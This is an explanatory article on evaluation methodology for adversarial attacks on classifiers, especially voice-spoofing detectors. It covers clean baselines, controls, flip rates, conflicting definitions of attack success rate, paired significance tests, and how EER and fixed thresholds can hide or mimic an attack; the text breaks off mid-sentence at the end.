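# Baselines and controls in adversarial evaluations of classifiers

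## What an adversarial evaluation of a detector measures

An adversarial evaluation tests a classifier by altering its inputs to make it fail and counting the errors. Researchers have run such tests on spam filters, malware scanners and image classifiers, and since 2019 on detectors that distinguish real voice recordings from synthetic ones. The count includes both errors caused by the alterations and errors the classifier would have made without them. Until someone separates the two, a high count may come from a strong attack or a weak detector.

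### Scores, thresholds and attacks

Many two-class classifiers work in two steps. A model turns the input into a single number, the score, and a rule compares that score with a threshold. A spam filter might score each message between 0 and 1 and divert everything above 0.8. An operator can change the threshold without retraining the model, and this will change the classifier's errors.

An adversarial attack is a change to an input intended to make a classifier mislabel it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses "evasion attack" for an attack on a trained model and "adversarial example" for the altered input. It traces early cases to theoretical work in 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. The modern literature grew rapidly after 2013, when two groups independently found that they could compute effective alterations from a model's gradients, which measure how its output responds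 to small changes in each input value.

An attack result should be reported with a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe this as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The attacker's goal may be to cause any misclassification, or only errors in one direction. For example, someone defending a malware scanner worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless, and may not care about harmless programs flagged as malicious.

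An attacker's capabilities are defined mostly by how much they may change an input. Usually, an altered input x′ is allowed only if its distance from the original x stays within a budget, D(x, x′) ≤ ε. For an image, this often means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. The assumption is that such a small change doesn't alter the true class, so if the classifier's prediction changes, the new prediction must be wrong.

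A white-box attacker knows the model and its parameters, while a black-box attacker knows nothing about its internals and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Black-box attackers often use transfer attacks, which they prepare on one model, typically a substitute they trained themselves, and then try unchanged on another.

Two gradient methods are common in the literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes which direction to move each input value to increase the model's error, then moves every value by the full budget in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and brings the input back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside.

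### Spoofing detectors

Speaker verification is the task of checking whether a voice belongs to a claimed person, such as a customer phoning a bank. It works well against impostors who speak in their own voices, but badly against fake speech. Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019), in *ASVspoof 2019*, tested one verification system on a public database of real and fake speech. Its equal error rate, meaning the error rate at the threshold where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally frequent, was 2.48% against impostors using their own voices. Against fake speech from 13 generators, the rate ranged from 3.92% to 64.52%, depending on the generator.

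Verification fails in this way because a good clone does have the right voice. Catching the clone takes a second classifier, a spoofing detector (called a countermeasure in the speech literature), which separates bona fide speech from spoofed speech. Bona fide speech is a real recording of a person speaking. Spoofed speech may be synthetic (generated from text), converted from one person's voice into another's, or a replayed recording. The detector gives each recording one score, and by convention a higher score means that the recording is more likely bona fide. It can work alongside speaker verification, so that a caller must satisfy both, or alone. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) lists telephone fraud, forensics and disinformation on social media among the stand-alone uses, where there is often no claimed identity to verify.

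The terminology is confusing because speech researchers also call the fakes themselves "spoofing attacks". An ordinary synthetic voice is one of the two classes the detector has to recognise, so a test set full of such voices is still a clean test set. The adversarial attack begins when someone alters a recording further to mislead the detector. This boundary is less clear in ASVspoof 5, the latest edition of the challenge series behind these databases, because the people who supplied fakes first tried them on stand-in detectors and tuned their voice generators on the results (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024, *ASVspoof 5*).

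Attack studies often use the same few detectors. RawNet2 and AASIST both take the raw waveform as input, and the versions used as ASVspoof 5 baselines take four seconds of it. RawNet2 passes the waveform through a fixed bank of 20 filters, then through six residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them) and a recurrent layer that summarizes the whole utterance. AASIST starts with a RawNet2-type encoder and adds graph attention layers, which learn how features from different frequencies and times relate to one another. RawGAT-ST, from the 2021 paper *End-to-end spectro-temporal graph attention networks*, also applies graph attention to frequency and time.

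The other family feeds the output of a large self-supervised speech model, such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, into a fairly small classifier. Self-supervised means that the model learned the regularities of speech from huge quantities of unlabeled recordings. Developers then fine-tune it together with the classifier on real and fake examples. Such detectors dominated the part of ASVspoof 5 that allowed outside training data, and Wang and colleagues found in 2026 that error rates were lower in that part than in the part that didn't allow it.

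### Counting a detector's errors

A spoofing detector can make two kinds of error. False acceptance is accepting spoofed speech as real, and false rejection is rejecting real speech as spoofed. In an invented example, five real recordings score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five spoofed ones score 0.65, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector rejects the real recording at 0.3 and accepts the spoofed one at 0.65, so both error rates are 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.68 eliminates the false acceptance, but the detector then rejects two of the five real recordings.

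The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptance and false rejection are equal, which in this example is 20%. The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots correct acceptances against false ones across all thresholds, but the AUC can be computed more directly by pairing every bona fide recording with every spoofed one and taking the share of pairs in which the bona fide recording scores higher. The ten recordings make 25 pairs, and the bona fide recording scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUC is 0.88. A perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and a random one gives about 0.5.

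### Errors the attack caused, and errors it found

Suppose a laboratory alters 100 fake recordings and the detector passes 70 of them as real. The laboratory reports an attack success rate of 70%, which counts every altered fake that passed, including any that the detector had also passed before alteration. The rate therefore doesn't show how many fakes passed because of the attack.

How many of the 70 errors the attack caused depends on how many of the 100 fakes the detector misses when they are unaltered, which the laboratory has not reported. If it misses none, the attack caused all 70 errors. If it misses 40, the attack added a net 30 errors, and the detector was already performing badly without it. If it misses 70, the attack may have had no effect. The detector misses 70 altered fakes in every case, so the altered recordings alone cannot show which case holds.

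Measuring the effect of an attack on a detector raises a causal question about how many of the errors seen under attack would have occurred without it. Such questions are hard to answer in medicine because one patient cannot both take a drug and go without it. But a detector can be run on both the original and the altered version of a recording, and if the model is fixed, the first run doesn't affect the second. Anyone who has the original files can therefore usually count these errors easily.

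Clean performance is how well a classifier does on a test set to which no attack has been applied. A clean baseline is clean performance measured on the same data as the attacked result, with the same model and threshold. The difference matters whenever an evaluator takes a figure from the detector's original publication. Suppose the developers reported that the detector missed 1% of fakes in their own collection, and the laboratory's 100 fakes come from somewhere else. Subtracting 1 from the 70 fakes missed under attack would attribute 69 errors to the attack. The correct number to subtract is 40, which is how many of the laboratory's fakes the detector misses without an attack.

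Papers also differ in what they count as an adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues note that papers often, but not always, require the classifier to have been right about the original input. Under this stricter rule, only the 60 fakes that the detector caught before they were altered are eligible. If the 40 it missed stay missed, the same experiment yields 30 successes out of 60, or 50%. Both figures are defensible, but a reader can't interpret either one without knowing the counting rule.

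### What a control adds to a baseline

Comparison with a clean baseline shows whether a detector does worse on altered recordings than on untouched ones, but not which part of the alteration was responsible. An attack on speech usually has several parts. The attacker may convert the waveform into a spectrum, add the computed change, and rebuild a waveform from the result. Conversion and rebuilding can themselves leave traces, and a detector that relies on signs of artificial processing might well react to them.

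A control repeats the attack without the part being tested. To test the computed change, the evaluator would convert and rebuild the same fakes in the same way but leave the change out. If the detector misses 40 of the fakes when they are untouched, 55 when they are only converted and rebuilt, and 70 when they are attacked, the processing accounts for 15 of the 30 added errors and the computed change for the other 15. An evaluator with only the untouched baseline would have attributed all 30 to the computed change. Another control could replace the computed change with random noise of the same size, to test whether the change's exact shape matters.

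### The first attacks on spoofing detectors

The line of work began with Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification*, who described their study as the first of its kind. They trained three detectors on the ASVspoof 2019 database: a large and a small version of one network design (LCNN-big and LCNN-small) and a small network of another design (SENet12). Then they attacked each with FGSM and PGD under three budgets. The budget ε limited how far any value in a recording's spectrum could move. Their white-box results, as EERs in per cent, show the smallest and the largest budget beside the detectors' performance without an attack:

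| Detector | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 5 | PGD, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN-big | 3.9 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 48.5 | 93.1 |
| LCNN-small | 6.2 | 7.6 | 17.4 | 48.4 | 89.8 |
| SENet12 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 51.6 | 87.2 |

The first column of figures changes how the others read. An EER of 4.7% under attack sounds like a small success for the attacker, yet the detector had an EER of 3.9% on the same evaluation set beforehand, so the attack added less than one percentage point. At the other end, no plausible amount of clean error explains 93.1%. An EER far above 50% means that the detector's ranking has turned over, with fakes mostly scoring above real speech. (An EER brings its own threshold with it, recomputed on the attacked recordings, so these comparisons hold the data and the model constant but not the threshold.)

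The experimenters applied the attack to the spectrum, then reconstructed a waveform using the original recording's phase. They reported no control in which they rebuilt the audio without the change. Their weakest condition, FGSM at ε = 0.1, is a partial substitute, because those recordings went through the same reconstruction and the EERs rose by only 0.8 to 1.7 points. Unless the small change cancelled out damage from the rebuilding, which seems unlikely for a change designed to raise the error, the processing alone cannot explain the collapse at larger budgets. It could still explain much of the rise at the smallest budget.

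Liu and colleagues also tested whether people could hear the difference by having five listeners compare 50 pairs of original recordings and versions altered with PGD at the largest budget. The listeners matched them to a reference correctly 48.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. Transfer attacks between the three detectors also worked. Recordings altered using the large network were more effective against the two small networks than the small networks' recordings were against the large one.

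The ASVspoof challenge first included adversarial attacks in its fifth edition, in 2024. Seven of the 16 kinds of fake in its evaluation set are adversarial, made by running spoofed speech through filters called Malafide, which targets spoofing detectors, and Malacopula, which targets speaker verification. For most of the seven, the set also contains unfiltered speech from the same generator, which can serve as a baseline. Wang and colleagues reported in 2026 on the part of the challenge restricted to the official training data. Across the better half of the entries, Malafide substantially raised the detection cost, a weighted sum of the two error rates, for one synthetic voice. Malacopula harmed these entries less, and the top-ranked detector did better on two of the sets filtered with Malacopula than on the corresponding unfiltered speech.

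## How errors made without an attack enter the attack success rate

The top-ranked ASVspoof 5 detector did better on some filtered speech than on unfiltered speech from the same generator. This suggests that altering a recording can correct an error as well as cause one. Subtracting the number of errors without the attack from the number with it hides the corrections, because each one cancels out a new error. To count both, an evaluator has to compare each recording's results with and without the attack.

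### Four outcomes for each input

Let e₀ be the clean error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without the attack, and e₁ the attacked error, the share it gets wrong with the attack. The flip rate s is the share of initially correct inputs that the attack turns into errors. Since an attack can also backfire, let r be the share of initially wrong inputs that it makes right. Every input falls into one of four cells:

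| Without the attack | Right under attack | Wrong under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (1 − e₀)(1 − s) | (1 − e₀)s | 1 − e₀ |
| Wrong | e₀r | e₀(1 − r) | e₀ |
| Total | 1 − e₁ | e₁ | 1 |

Adding up the errors under attack gives

e₁ = e₀(1 − r) + (1 − e₀)s.

The first term is the clean error that remains, and the second is new error. Subtracting e₀ from both sides gives e₁ − e₀ = (1 − e₀)s − e₀r, the rate of new errors minus the rate of corrected ones.

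In the earlier example, the laboratory's detector missed 40 of 100 fakes before they were altered and 70 afterwards. If the 40 stayed missed, the flip rate is 50%. If the attack corrected ten of them, only 30 of the 70 errors are old ones, so the attack must have flipped 40 of the 60 fakes that the detector had caught, or 67%. At the extreme, it could have flipped all 60 and corrected 30. The totals are the same in every case, so a reader who has only e₀ and e₁ can calculate a minimum for the flip rate, (e₁ − e₀)/(1 − e₀). The true rate equals that minimum only when the attack corrects no errors (r = 0).

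Some measures make r zero by definition. One common definition of robustness, which Carlini and colleagues set out, is the average worst-case loss within the perturbation budget. For each input, the attacker uses whichever permitted alteration causes the highest loss. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, this average is e₁. Leaving an input unaltered is always within the budget, so an input that the classifier gets wrong before the attack also counts as an error after it. The worst-case error rate therefore includes all of the clean error. When the attack is a fixed alteration, such as a filter or a file prepared on another model, the evaluator can't assume that r is zero and has to count the corrections.

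The formula should cover only the inputs under attack. For a spoofing detector these are usually the fakes, so e₀ and e₁ are false acceptance rates. If the laboratory added 100 untouched real recordings and the detector wrongly rejected five of them, the pooled error would be 75 out of 200, or 37.5%, although the attack had caused just as many errors as before. The formula also requires a fixed threshold, so it doesn't apply directly to the EER.

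### One attack on two detectors

Suppose an attack makes a detector miss 30% of the fakes it would otherwise catch and corrects none of its mistakes. Against a detector with a clean error of 2%, the attacked error is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.30, or 31.4%. Against a detector with a clean error of 45%, it is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.30, or 61.5%. The attack flips the same share of correct answers in both cases, but the attacked errors alone make it look about twice as strong against the second detector.

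Subtracting the clean error instead makes the second detector look more robust. The attack adds 29.4 percentage points to the first detector's error but only 16.5 to the second's, because the second detector classified fewer inputs correctly before the attack. About 6% of the first detector's errors under attack were already present without it, compared with 73% of the second's.

Readers can also calculate the flip rate from the reported success rate and the clean error. Suppose a paper reports that 60% of altered fakes pass, counting those that passed before alteration, and that every fake that passed before still passes. If the clean error was 0%, the flip rate is 60%. If it was 45%, the classifier caught 55 of every 100 fakes before alteration and the attack made 15 of those pass, so the flip rate is 27%. If the clean error was 60%, the flip rate is zero.

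### What counts as a success

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that the meaning of "attack success rate" differs across studies of generative AI, and even within them. They cite a study in which 31% to 52% of unmodified inputs, depending on the model, already counted as successes.

The broadest definition, which gives the laboratory's 70%, counts every error under attack, including those the classifier already made without the attack. *LimeAttack* (2023), a paper on attacking text classifiers, uses this definition, as does SecML-Torch, a software library for testing the security of models. SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.metrics.classification* computes the success rate of an untargeted attack, one that aims for any wrong label, as one minus the accuracy on the attacked inputs. By this definition, an attack that changes nothing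 has a success rate equal to the clean error.

For targeted attacks, which aim for a particular label, the same code counts an attack as successful whenever the input receives that label. This could mislead someone testing a spoofing detector. If they ran the code on both real and fake speech with "bona fide" as the target, every real recording that the detector correctly accepted would count as a successful attack.

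Other definitions require the classifier to have been right before the attack. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) includes this condition. TextAttack, an open-source library for attacking language models, applies it by skipping inputs that the model already misclassifies, according to its page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* In the page's example, the model misclassified 43 of 200 film reviews at the start, so TextAttack attacked the other 157 and changed the model's prediction on 128 of them. It reports a success rate of 81.5% (128 out of 157) and an accuracy under attack of 14.5% (the 29 reviews still classified correctly, out of 200).

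In the notation above, e₀ is 21.5%, s is 81.5% and e₁ is 85.5%. Here r is zero because the software doesn't attack the 43 misclassified reviews, so none of them can become correct. SecML-Torch's formula would give a success rate of 85.5% for the same outcomes. The gap is small because the attack is strong. If it had flipped only 16 of the 157 correctly classified reviews, the two rates would have been 10% and 29.5%.

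OpenAttack, another library for attacking text models, divides successes by all inputs in the dataset and counts a success whenever the attack returns an altered text. Its rate therefore depends on what the attack returns for inputs the classifier already got wrong. If it returns nothing for them, the rate is the share of all inputs that the attack flipped from correct to wrong, which would be 128 out of 200, or 64%, for the film reviews.

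Some papers define a successful attack without using the true label. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) defines an adversarial image by a changed prediction, f(x) ≠ f(x′). *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) likewise counts a sentence as a success if the classifier gives it a different label from the original. Carlini and colleagues also mention this practice. With only two classes, an attack can then count as a success for correcting the classifier's error. For example, a detector might label a fake as real but label the altered version as fake.

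The simple difference, e₁ − e₀, also has more than one name. *TextDecepter* (2020) calls the drop in accuracy on 1,000 test samples the attack success rate. *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2024) calls the drop the "attack decrease rate" and separately reports a success rate, which is the number of adversarial examples divided by the number of sampled inputs. Its "accuracy" is an average of the model's prediction scores, so the drop may partly reflect lower confidence on inputs whose predicted labels never changed.

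Relative measures divide the drop in performance by a reference value. ImageNet-C is a benchmark of photographs degraded by noise, blur and similar effects. Its relative corruption error divides the rise in a model's error from clean to degraded images by the same rise for AlexNet, an older network used for reference. No attacker is involved, but the clean error matters in the same way, because a model that starts out with many errors has less room to get worse and so can look robust. PromptBench, a benchmark that alters the instructions given to language models, uses a performance drop rate, which is one minus the ratio of performance after the attack to performance before it. If performance means accuracy, this equals (e₁ − e₀)/(1 − e₀), the minimum flip rate derived above.

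The laboratory's 100 fakes show how far these measures can diverge. In both columns of figures the detector misses 40 fakes without the attack and 70 with it:

| Measure | Formula | Attack corrects none | Attack corrects ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error over all attacked inputs | e₁ | 70% | 70% |
| Flip rate | s | 50% | 67% |
| Flips as a share of all inputs | (1 − e₀)s | 30% | 40% |
| Any change of label | (1 − e₀)s + e₀r | 30% | 50% |
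| Simple difference | e₁ − e₀ | 30 points | 30 points |
| Relative loss of accuracy | (e₁ − e₀)/(1 − e₀) | 50% | 50% |

The error over all attacked inputs, the simple difference and the relative loss of accuracy are the same in both columns because they depend only on the totals. The other measures require each input's outcome both with and without the attack.

### Whether the flip rate flatters a weak detector

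The flip rate can make a bad detector look good because it leaves out errors that were there before the attack. Suppose a detector misses 90 of 100 fakes without an attack and catches only the ten crudest. If an attack flips two of those ten, the flip rate is 20%. A detector that misses only 2% of fakes without an attack but has a flip rate of 30% looks worse by this measure, yet it misses 31.4% of the altered fakes, compared with 92% for the first detector.

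A similar reversal occurs in results that Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, published when they introduced the library. They trained a small neural network to judge the sentiment of sentences, then trained another version on sentences altered by an attack called TextFooler, to make it more robust. They tested both versions against five attacks. Their table gives accuracies, from which the following error and flip rates follow, assuming that both versions faced the same test sentences and that no attack corrected an error (all figures in per cent):

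| Attack | Error, standard | Error, retrained | Flip rate, standard | Flip rate, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 38.2 | – | – |
| TextFooler | 97.8 | 70.4 | 97.1 | 52.1 |
| DeepWordBug | 76.5 | 59.9 | 69.7 | 35.2 |
| BAE | 74.5 | 60.6 | 67.0 | 36.4 |
| Pruthi | 41.0 | 47.4 | 23.7 | 15.0 |
| HotFlip | 35.4 | 44.3 | 16.5 | 9.9 |

The retrained version has the lower flip rate in all five rows, so a comparison of flip rates alone would favor it in every case. It also makes fewer errors overall against the three stronger attacks, but it makes more than the standard version against Pruthi and HotFlip. Retraining reduced the error that Pruthi adds from about 18 points to 9, and the error that HotFlip adds from about 13 points to 6, but both reductions are smaller than the 15-point drop in clean accuracy that retraining caused.

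The retrained network has lower flip rates, possibly because retraining made it harder to fool on any given sentence, or because it now gets only the easier sentences right, and those may be harder to flip. To separate these explanations, an evaluator can compare the two versions' flip rates on only the sentences that both get right before the attack. This takes both versions' outcomes on each sentence, because the published averages aren't enough. Counting only correct answers doesn't always favour the weaker model. If many of its correct answers are only just on the right side of the threshold, a small change may flip them.

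The objection is right about the flip rate on its own, but dropping the flip rate would bring back the original problem. Reporting e₀, e₁ and s together is better. An operator who expects altered fakes needs e₁, the share that will get through. Someone comparing attacks on one detector needs s, and e₀ shows how much of the detector's performance was left to attack. Whenever e₀ is above zero, a reader can also calculate r from the three figures as 1 − (e₁ − (1 − e₀)s)/e₀. If r is well above zero, the attack was correcting errors as well as causing them.

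### How much of the difference could be chance

If an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 recordings, another 100 recordings from the same source would probably give a slightly different count. For independent attempts, the standard error of a share p measured on n inputs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 50% to 70%. The Wilson method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 50% to 69%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many recordings.

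The flip rate is less certain than the attacked error because it is calculated from fewer inputs. If a detector misses 45 of 100 fakes without the attack and 60 with it, and the attack corrects none of the original misses, the flip rate is 15 out of 55, or 27%, with a 95% interval of 17% to 40%. A weak detector therefore needs a larger test set than a strong one for an equally precise flip rate.

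The same example shows why the evaluator should compare each fake's results with and without the attack when testing whether the attack had an effect. Both error counts come from the same 100 fakes, so if the attack corrected no errors, all 15 fakes whose classification changed went from right to wrong. The separate intervals for the clean and attacked error rates, about 36% to 55% and 50% to 69%, don't account for this pairing, and their overlap could make the 15 extra errors look like chance.

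McNemar's test, a standard test for paired outcomes like these, uses only the inputs whose outcome changed. If the attack had no overall effect, each change would be as likely to be a correction as a new error, like a toss of a fair coin. The probability that 15 tosses all come out the same way is about 0.00006. If the attack had instead caused 40 new errors and corrected 25, the totals would still be 45 and 60, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time. A test that treated the two counts as coming from separate sets of recordings would give a probability of about 3% in both cases, because it would use only the totals.

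McNemar's test is most useful when labels can change in both directions, as with a filter or a transfer attack. It is of little use for a worst-case attack or a TextAttack run, where the procedure rules out corrections. Even six flips would then give a p-value of about 0.03, whether the test set held ten recordings or ten thousand, so the interval around the flip rate is more informative. A detector whose output varies from run to run, perhaps because it scores a randomly chosen excerpt, also needs to be run twice on the untouched recordings to show how many labels change without an attack.

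Paired records also help when an evaluator tries several attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the worst outcome across all the attacks for each input, averaged over inputs. If two attacks each flip half of the inputs, together they may flip anywhere from half to all of them, and the two averages aren't enough to tell how many. SecML-Torch has a separate measure that combines attack runs this way. For untargeted attacks, this measure also counts clean errors, so it needs the same baseline as the single-attack rate.

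All these intervals and tests assume that the recordings are independent. In speech data they often aren't, because many files come from the same speaker or voice generator, and an attack that works on one file may well work on others from the same source. Suppose the 100 recordings come from ten speakers, with ten recordings each, and outcomes for the same speaker have a correlation of 0.2. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8, so the 100 recordings provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. The interval around 60% then widens to roughly 44% to 76%. An evaluator can recover some of the lost precision by using more speakers with fewer recordings from each.

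## How thresholds and error metrics can hide or mimic an attack

Flip rates require a fixed threshold, but most papers on spoofing detectors report the EER, which is measured at a threshold computed from each test set's true labels. A bank that screens phone calls doesn't know which calls are fake, so it has to choose a threshold in advance and keep it.

### One equal error rate, two causes

Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 2 for real speech and −2 for spoofed speech. With the threshold at 0, the detector rejects 2.3% of real recordings and accepts 2.3% of spoofed ones, so the EER is 2.3%.

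An attack then raises the scores of spoofed speech to N(0,1) and leaves the scores of real speech unchanged. The recomputed EER is 15.9%, at a new threshold of 1, halfway between the two means. But the deployed detector still uses a threshold of 0, so it now accepts 50% of spoofed speech and, as before, rejects 2.3% of real speech.

Now suppose we run the detector on an unfamiliar dataset, with no attack. Spoofed speech still scores N(−2,1), but real speech scores N(0,1), perhaps because of poorer microphones. The EER is again 15.9%, now at a threshold of −1. At the old threshold, the detector rejects 50% of real recordings and accepts only 2.3% of spoofed ones.

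The two EERs match because, with equal spreads, the EER depends only on the distance between the means, which falls from 4 to 2 in both cases. The AUC also depends only on this distance, so it falls from 0.998 to 0.921 in both cases.

Real detectors can behave in much the same way. Chen and Koppisetti (2026), in *Too Emotional to Be Fake?*, compared recordings in which the speaker's emotion stays constant with recordings in which it changes partway through. They set each detector's threshold at the EER point for the constant recordings and kept it for the others. Nobody had altered the speech to mislead a detector. On clips from online videos, the EER of a detector called XLS-R-Mamba rose by 14.5 percentage points when emotion changed. On acted conversations, AASIST's rose by 14.4. At the fixed thresholds, XLS-R-Mamba accepted 25.3 points more fakes and rejected slightly fewer real recordings,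 whereas AASIST rejected 24.4 points more real recordings and accepted fewer fakes. (AASIST's EER on the conversations was already 53.2% when emotion stayed constant, so it was failing before the change.)

The EER can also stay the same when a deployed detector fails. If a phone codec lowers every score in the example by 2, real speech scores N(0,1) and spoofed speech N(−4,1). The EER remains 2.3%, but the deployed detector, with its threshold still at 0, rejects half of all real speech. Zhou and Wang (2026) prove more generally, in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, that no strictly increasing transformation of the scores can change the EER. Every threshold on the new scores accepts exactly the same recordings as some threshold on the old ones.

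Chen and Koppisetti's data include a milder case of this. In pairs of recordings with the same speaker and text, changing the emotion led the detector XLS-R-SLS to score both real and fake speech as more genuine. At the fixed threshold, the share of fakes it accepted rose by 6.8 percentage points, but its EER rose only from 28.7% to 29.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Thresholds carried to new datasets

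Zhou and Wang measured the errors that result from reusing an old threshold on new data. They took a published detector that combines wav2vec 2.0 with an AASIST classifier, and set its threshold on the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation data, where its EER was 0.21%. At that threshold, the detector rejected 78.7% of real speech and accepted 0.3% of fakes on In-the-Wild, a collection of real-world recordings. Its EER there was 11.2%, which alone would suggest that the detector had got worse but still worked. On part of the ASVspoof 2021 deepfake data, the EER was 7.9%, and at the old threshold the detector rejected 33.9% of real speech and accepted 0.2% of fakes. These results come from one detector, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

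At the deployed threshold, the detector was missing almost none of the fakes before any attack. The In-the-Wild EER overstates this baseline, putting it at one fake in nine. If an attack on the fakes raised false acceptance at the deployed threshold to 30%, nearly all of those errors would be caused by the attack.

A fixed threshold can also make an attack look weak. In the codec example, an attack that raises the fakes' scores by 2 moves them from N(−4,1) to N(−2,1), and false acceptance at the old threshold rises from almost zero to only 2.3%. The same increase on the original data raised false acceptance to 50%. The EER rises from 2.3% to 15.9% on both datasets, so here it better measures how much separation the attack removed. An operator would still want the fixed-threshold figure, because it measures how many fakes would be accepted on that data.

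Operators sometimes try to correct a threshold using unlabelled recordings from the new source. Zhou and Wang tested seven such corrections. One treats the highest-scoring quarter of recordings as real and the lowest-scoring quarter as fake, then rescales the scores to fit. On In-the-Wild, it reduced the average of the two error rates from 39.5% to 24.4% without changing the EER. On the ASVspoof 2021 data, where 96% of recordings were fake, the same correction made the detector accept every recording. Refitting such a correction on attacked recordings changes the detector between the baseline and the attack, so an evaluator should keep it fixed for both runs.

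Some test sets contain no real speech, so an EER can't be computed for them. *When Spoof Detectors Travel* (2026), a study of fakes in 66 languages, instead sets one fixed threshold per detector using six pooled benchmarks. This measures false acceptance, but without real speech in each language, a low rate could reflect either good detection or a detector that rejects everything. Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025), in *AUDDT*, also use one threshold for all 31 datasets in their benchmark. They argue that choosing a threshold separately for each test set gives only an upper bound on the accuracy an operator could expect.

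### Error rates above 50%

A detector with an EER of 50% does no better than chance at its EER threshold. A higher EER, as in the results of Liu and colleagues, is a sign of reversed scores. So is an AUC below 0.5, which means that the detector scores the fake as more likely to be real in more than half of all real–fake pairs. The two measures usually agree, but they can disagree near chance. Zhu and colleagues report an EER of 51.5% and an AUC of 0.506 on one set of environmental sounds.

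EERs above 50% can exaggerate differences between attacks. If an attack in the example moves the scores of spoofed speech to N(2,1), the same distribution as real speech, the EER is 50% and the detector accepts 97.7% of the fakes at the old threshold. A stronger attack that moves the scores to N(5,1) raises the EER to 93.3%, but it can raise false acceptance at the old threshold by at most 2.3 percentage points. So the 93.1% EER that Liu and colleagues recorded for their strongest attack doesn't mean that nearly twice as many fakes would pass as with an attack whose EER is 50%.

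A detector's scores can be reversed without an attack. In Chen and Koppisetti's tests on acted conversations, a detector called SLIM had an EER of 84.4% and an AUC of 0.13 with no adversarial change, so an attack on this test set would start from scores that were already reversed. The way they built the test set may explain part of the reversal. Each real recording consisted of two pieces of speech joined together, while the voice generator produced each fake in one pass, and SLIM gave more fake-like scores to stretches containing a join.

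### Pooled figures and the choice of real recordings

An evaluation with several attacks can report an EER for each one or a single pooled EER for all the fakes. Suppose 90% of the fakes in the example are unaltered and score N(−2,1), while 10% are attacked and score N(0,1). Separately, the two groups have EERs of 2.3% and 15.9%. The pooled EER is 4.7%, at a threshold of about 0.32, where 37% of the attacked fakes pass. The pooled EER stays low because most of the fakes are unaltered. Changing the mix would change it even if every recording kept its score.

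Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025) show this with real detector scores in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*. Swapping one subset of recordings for another moved the EER threshold from −3.78 to 1.95. With both subsets, the threshold was −3.67, but it moved towards 1.95 when they kept only 10% or 1% of the first subset. They recommend computing a separate EER for each voice generator and reporting the worst as well as the average.

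Separate EERs still depend on the real recordings, even when the attack alters only fakes. In the example, the attack raises false acceptance at the old threshold from 2.3% to 50%, whatever real speech the evaluator uses. The EER is different:

| Scores of real speech | EER before attack | EER after attack | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(1,1) | 6.7% | 30.9% | 24 points |
| N(2,1) | 2.3% | 15.9% | 14 points |
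| N(3,1) | 0.6% | 6.7% | 6 points |

Subtracting the clean EER doesn't solve the problem, because the increase in EER under attack also depends on the real speech used in the test. Two laboratories could test the same fakes on the same detector with different real speech and report effects that differ by a factor of four.

A detector's EER can vary widely with the real speech used in the test. Kwok and colleagues paired fakes from 164 generators with nine collections of real speech, and one detector's average EER ranged from 1% with clean recordings of news sentences to 22% with interviews. In *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025) analysed results from a cross-testing framework and likewise found conversational speech consistently hardest. Researchers who report an EER for attacked fakes therefore need to state which real recordings they used,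 and to use the same ones for the clean baseline.

### What the ASVspoof 5 metrics show

ASVspoof 5 replaced the EER as the main metric for stand-alone detectors with a detection cost function:

DCF = β·P_miss + P_fa

P_miss is the false rejection rate and P_fa the false acceptance rate, both at a given threshold. The organisers assumed that 5% of recordings are fake and weighted accepting a fake ten times as heavily as rejecting a real recording. The weight on P_miss is therefore β = (1/10) × (95/5) = 1.9. A detector that accepts everything has a DCF of 1, and one that rejects everything has a DCF of 1.9.

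The minimum DCF is the lowest DCF at any threshold. Like the EER, it uses the test labels to choose the threshold, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. The actual DCF uses a fixed threshold of −log β, about −0.64.

That threshold makes sense only if the score is a log-likelihood ratio, meaning the logarithm of how many times more probable the recording is if the speech is real than if it is spoofed. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) explains why. A detector should accept a recording when accepting it has a lower expected cost than rejecting it. If the scores are true log-likelihood ratios, the costs and the assumed share of fakes alone determine the threshold for doing so. Few detectors produce such scores directly, so developers calibrate the raw scores, often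 by multiplying them by one constant and adding another, both fitted on labelled recordings.

A further metric, C_llr, measures the quality of the scores s as log-likelihood ratios without choosing a threshold:

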